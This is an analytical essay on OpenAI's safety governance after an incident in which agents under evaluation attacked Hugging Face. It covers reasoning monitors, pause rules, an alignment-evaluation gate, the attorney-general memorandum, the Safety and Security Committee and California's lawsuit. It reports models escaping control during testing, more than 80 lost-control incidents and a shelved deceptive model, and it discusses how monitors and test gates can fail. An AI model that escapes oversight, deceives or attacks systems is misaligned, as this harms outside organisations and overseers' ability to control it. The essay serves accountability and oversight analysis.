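The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Any misbehaviour rate OpenAI calculated from its monitors would therefore have excluded these evaluations. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring".

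After further testing, OpenAI said it believed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. This is the company's own judgement, and it is awkward because it implies that OpenAI protected outsiders better from its customers' use of its models than from its own tests. If the judgement is right, whether the models were dangerous depended on the setting, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument even though the incident was an accident and not misuse.

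OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, the first time it had halted any part of development over safety. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it then extended the requirement to all of Astra's work with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

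OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the activity. This new rule means staff need a good reason to let an activity continue, whereas on 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. The rule also lets an outside assessor check how many serious alerts led to a pause or a documented false alarm within the time allowed.

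### A gate before wider use

OpenAI also introduced what Lehane calls a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" for Astra. The model had to pass tests of its behaviour before more of the company's staff could use it. Such a gate makes a test of steering part of governance, because a bad result blocks access instead of just appearing in a report. It also leaves a record, so people can later count the models it stopped and the incidents involving models it let through.

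The gate works only if its tests resemble real use. In July 2026, OpenAI reported giving some staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods, then suspending access after seeing kinds of failure its existing tests had missed. It built new tests from those failures. Models that improved on the new tests also behaved more safely in use, which is good evidence that a realistic test can predict behaviour. The company still concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything, so it also needs to monitor models after they pass the gate and be able to withdraw them.

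The tests must also stay hard for a faulty model to pass, and repeated attempts make passing by luck more likely. Suppose a model with a serious hidden fault has a 20% chance of passing each time, and its developer keeps making small changes that do not remove the fault. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in five is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A developer that reworks a failed model, as OpenAI plans to do with the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, therefore needs new tests that it did not use to guide the repairs.

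A check before wider internal use comes too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being evaluated, so a rule that applies only after evaluation would not have stopped them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes an earlier check that would require developers to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries.

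Finally, somebody has to set the pass mark before seeing the results and keep it unchanged as a launch date approaches. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers under the *Preparedness Framework*. If they can also overrule the alignment gate, it will be only as strict as they are willing to be when a failed test threatens a product they want to sell.

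## Who answers for a mission, and who can enforce it

OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers, but a committee of the nonprofit's board can overrule the leaders. Two state attorneys general can challenge the board if it neglects its duties. OpenAI's Charter declared a duty to humanity without identifying who could complain about a breach, and these arrangements partly address that omission. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

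In 2024, OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, reviewed the plan, and OpenAI changed it under pressure from them. The business still became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

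### What OpenAI agreed to

A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out California's terms, and Delaware's are largely the same. The nonprofit and the company must have the same mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI could reword the mission on its tax form just by filing the next one. To change the company's mission now, it needs the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before approving.

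The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, but it is less clear that anyone could enforce them. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI does not appear in the company's certificate of incorporation. Critics who had asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring argue in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the promise therefore does not legally bind the company. The Charter might still be useful as evidence, since directors who ignored it would have to explain what other principles they had followed.

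Under the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, directors balance stockholders' financial interests against other people's. On safety and security, however, the memorandum requires the directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits or any other interest. If a three-month delay to fix a dangerous model would cost the company $2 billion in sales, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore it.

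The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays with the nonprofit, and the company must give it a contractual right to approve actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

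The company must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Superior Court in San Francisco decides disputes between the two sides about the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI and the attorney general are the only parties, so a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement can complain to Bonta but probably can't sue under it.

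Willison notes that the IRS, the US federal tax authority, can also use the mission on a nonprofit's tax form to judge whether the nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. But revoking the exemption would punish the charity without making any model safer.

### A mission without "safely"

OpenAI's nonprofit dropped the word "safely" from the mission on its tax form for 2024. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* presents Ebrahim's argument that it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety because neither mission explicitly mentions it. He also blamed OpenAI's board for apparently abandoning its mission of safety and the two attorneys general for letting it do so.

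The memorandum partly answers this criticism, because separate clauses give the boards duties about safety whether or not the mission mentions it. Directors who delayed a repair to protect revenue would break the rule against considering stockholders' interests, however the mission was worded. The SSC's members also couldn't excuse a dangerous release by claiming they had no power to stop it.

But the safety clause only restricts directors' reasons for a decision, without specifying how safe a model has to be. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster but could speed up cancer research by a year. A director who votes to release it because the share price will rise breaks the rule, while one who votes to release it to help cancer patients is pursuing the mission as they see it. To show a breach, the attorney general would need minutes, emails or testimony about why the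 directors voted as they did.

The word "safely" would make the second director's argument harder, since a benefit that comes with a serious risk of disaster is not obviously a safe one. But the director could still reply that one in 1,000 is safe enough. Ebrahim is therefore right that the mission gives the boards a weak standard. Restoring the word would improve that standard only a little, and a published limit on acceptable risk would help more.

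Delaware's announcement also describes OpenAI's mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. This is Jennings's paraphrase, and a court would start from the mission's actual words, but it shows that one of the two officials who might enforce the mission considers safety part of it. Ebrahim's charge against the attorneys general therefore seems too harsh.

The nonprofit owns 26% of the company's stock, but it alone appoints the directors, through a special class of stock. Ebrahim also wrote that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, which confuses ownership with control. Not For Private Gain identified a more specific weakness, which is that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow the shareholdings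 Ebrahim reported, investors could reach two-thirds without the nonprofit, but only with Microsoft's 27%. The nonprofit would then choose the replacements.

The nonprofit also has a financial interest in growth. It owns stock in the company and will receive more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. On safety, the directors are not allowed to consider the interests of stockholders, including the nonprofit. But a higher share price would give the nonprofit more to spend on curing diseases, so a director could present a profitable launch as good for the mission.

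### Which decisions count as safety

The strictest rules in the memorandum apply only to "safety and security issues", a phrase it doesn't define precisely. For example, OpenAI Group might want to sell a reliable, obedient model to the interior ministry that watches opposition meetings. If the sale raises such an issue, the directors must consider only the mission, and the SSC can block the sale. Otherwise, the directors can also consider what the ministry will pay, and the SSC may have no say.

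A bookkeeping model that deletes entries is much more clearly a "safety" problem, in the usual sense of the word, than a well-behaved model used by the wrong people. The memorandum may therefore protect people better against steering failures than against bad decisions about use. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the contract that defines the committee's approval right and to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The nonprofit board's September 2024 resolution, which sets out the committee's authority, was not public either.

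The critics regretted in 2025 that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying either, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

### The committee's record

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He described two formal requests to delay a model and said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this is because the company respects the committee or because the delays were short and did it little harm.

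The testimony of Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, fits less well with the memorandum. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The question was about safety research, and the nonprofit does none, so his answer was accurate. But he left out the nonprofit's oversight of the company, the main safety role the memorandum gives it.

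That job requires staff, but according to the September review, the SSC consisted of part-time directors, and there was no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them, though it had hired staff to give away money. The company must provide the nonprofit with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. OpenAI has not disclosed what the nonprofit has requested or received.

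The Hugging Face incident was a hard test of this arrangement. Employees made safety decisions about how to isolate the models, whether to keep watching them and when to restart the evaluations. The reviewers could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said afterwards that the SSC would oversee its investigation. If the SSC first heard of the problem after the attack, it could still improve later decisions, but its power to halt releases would not have helped here because the models were still in testing.

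Not For Private Gain comes from staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They had opposed the restructuring, so they probably looked hard for failures. They checked 20 commitments, judged that OpenAI had kept five, and presumed that it had kept another eight. They found no definite breach, but they had doubts about the following commitments.

| Commitment | Judgement in September 2026 | Reason |
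|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts on safety | Potentially broken | The Hugging Face incident and others |
| Free staff and resources for the nonprofit | Potentially broken | No visible staff for oversight, and no chief executive |
| A majority of independent company directors | Potentially broken | Many directors have business ties to OpenAI or its industry |
| Protection of teenagers and others | Partly kept | Some new measures, but lawsuits over whether they are enough |
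| Conflict-of-interest rules and independent committees | Uncertain | No public confirmation of who sits on the committees |
| A second director who serves only the nonprofit | Not yet due | No appointment |
| An annual public report | Not yet due | No report |

The eight commitments that the critics presumed OpenAI had kept are almost as important as the ones they doubted. They presumed this because they had seen no evidence to the contrary, but for several of the commitments an outsider would see no evidence either way. For example, the executives' meetings with the attorney general's office leave no public record.

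Whether a director counts as independent depends on who defines independence. Altman was the only director who worked in the company's management, but the memorandum lets the company's board decide whether a director's outside interests could affect their judgement. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and customers may want cheap and capable models as much as investors do.

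### The second director and the first report

The OpenAI Foundation filled the gap on its board on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and he can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. His definition of alignment excludes decisions about who may use a system, and his new position gives him a part in some of them.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is a good standard for the SSC too, but the committee can't meet it while its decisions remain secret.

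The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, described the appointment as last-minute and the bare minimum. The first criticism is a little unfair, since the appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline. The second is accurate, because the memorandum required one more director and OpenAI appointed one. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also still sit on the company's board. If a simple majority decides, the nonprofit needs six votes to remove someone from that board. Even if Kolter and Christiano voted in favour, at least four of the six votes would have to come from directors who sit on both boards.

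Directors who serve both the nonprofit and the company must take annual training on their separate duties. The training can teach them which duty applies to a decision, but it doesn't give the nonprofit a second opinion when the same nine people have already decided the matter at the company.

The apparent lack of a first annual report is harder to explain. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the natural reading of "at least annually" is that a report was due by about the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by September, and none appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI might argue that the wording sets no date for the first report. Even then, a company that wanted to show its progress could have published something after a year in which its models attacked another company.

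A useful report would also have to define progress. OpenAI could count ChatGPT's users, the nonprofit's grants or the releases that the SSC delayed, and each would support a different account of how AGI benefits humanity. The memorandum requires reports that "demonstrate" progress but doesn't specify a measure, so OpenAI can choose one after it has seen the results.

### A framework with penalties

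OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* is voluntary, while OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European code of practice. According to the September review by Not For Private Gain, OpenAI faces penalties under the California law if it breaks the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The critics call that framework a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework*.

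| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach, which can exceed legal requirements | Meeting the baseline requirements of the law |
| A model reaches a critical level of ability | OpenAI stops further development | No matching rule |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from them |
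| Models that only OpenAI's staff use | Covered | Covered only for some risks, such as a model evading oversight |
| Penalties in California for a breach | None specific to the framework | Yes |

OpenAI says that the two documents together describe its practices, and that the voluntary one may define catastrophic risk differently. The legal framework is also broader in that it covers harmful manipulation, whereas the critical levels at which OpenAI stops development under the voluntary framework concern biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, so a regulator does not yet have much to enforce.

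The comparison still suggests that the law discourages firm promises. If a developer writes its own rules and the state penalises it for breaking them, each extra promise increases the risk of a penalty. A cautious lawyer would put the firmest promises in the voluntary document and leave phrases such as "may solicit" in the enforceable one. The texts do not show whether this happened at OpenAI, but the incentive exists for any developer. Minimum standards in the law would weaken that incentive, because a developer could not avoid them by promising less.

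OpenAI let the voluntary framework fall out of date. By September 2026 it had not revised the framework for 17 months, despite planning to review it at least once a year. The text did not mention that the SSC could stop a deployment. OpenAI had intended to add safeguards for models with critical abilities before any model reached that level, but it designated Astra as having critical hacking abilities before making the update. It promised to revise the document while it slowed some of its training. The Preparedness team's uncertain status probably made it harder to keep the framework current.

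The SSC has a role in both frameworks, but its role in the legal framework is limited. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to that framework and present important ones to the SSC "for oversight", then publish the reasons within 30 days. The text does not explicitly give the SSC a vote on those changes. The SSC's power to halt a release comes from the memorandum, so it could still stop a model that satisfied both frameworks.

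### What has reached a court

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI failed in May 2026 because he had brought it too late. The court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached the founding mission, so neither OpenAI nor Musk's supporters can fairly cite the verdict as proof of their position.

An attorney general would start from a stronger position than Musk did. Musk had to argue that communications from the company's early days had created a charitable trust, whereas Bonta has a signed agreement and legal authority to supervise charities that hold assets in California. The memorandum also does not affect anyone's rights in other lawsuits, so OpenAI could not use it to defeat a private claim.

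When Bonta did sue, on 16 November 2026, he relied on other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to a business whether or not it has a mission. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of endangering people by testing powerful models without proper monitoring. The defendants are the company and the foundation that oversees it.

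The choice of law makes sense because, to prove that AGI does not benefit "all of humanity", a lawyer would have to add up gains and losses across the world. It is much easier to check a statement that OpenAI tested its models under constant supervision against records of who was watching. Specific claims about steering may therefore expose a developer to more legal risk than a grand promise about society, which is bad if it encourages companies to publish only grand promises.

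The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the court accepts that argument, voluntary rules such as the *Preparedness Framework* could acquire some legal force, because a company that advertises its rules and then ignores them may be deceiving its customers.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court found 80 violations and held both defendants responsible for all of them, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). That is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. More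 importantly, California also wants the company to change its practices and surrender any profits it made from the alleged violations.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the response of OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri. He said that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He is right that other developers have had similar incidents, since models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organisations' systems. But that would not excuse a misleading statement, if OpenAI made one. No court has yet tested the allegations.

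The case also raises doubts about the memorandum's information-sharing arrangements. OpenAI had agreed to meet regularly with Bonta's office and give it timely information about the company's operations. The office still served a subpoena in September, and the complaint alleges that the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the meetings were a poor substitute for the power to demand documents. But a prosecutor preparing a case might subpoena even a company that cooperated fully, so the subpoena alone does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement.

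### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar purpose to the OpenAI nonprofit's board but works mainly through appointments. Unlike the SSC, it has no general power to halt a release. Its closest equivalent is the power to withhold approval from some of the company's Risk Reports.

The trust has one clear advantage: its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, while the OpenAI nonprofit's wealth depends on the company it supervises. OpenAI's arrangement has stronger outside enforcement, because state attorneys general supervise charities and the 2025 agreements give them specific commitments to check. Not For Private Gain observed that under OpenAI's original plan, only shareholders would have had recourse if the company disregarded its mission. Anthropic is closer to that position. Its trustees can vote against a director, but no public official is responsible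 for making them do so.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) doubts that such differences matter much. She compares Google, an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". Training and running AI costs so much that each company has to satisfy investors, whatever its legal form.

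Her argument explains why OpenAI restructured. It fits less well with OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra the day before a major event, although a deceptive model could also have driven customers away. A clearer test would be a case in which the SSC or the trust blocked the release of a model that was likely to sell well and whose faults were unlikely to become public. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed such a case.

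Some enforcement doesn't depend on a company's structure. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The FTC can examine whether the companies' statements to customers were true without deciding what would benefit humanity.
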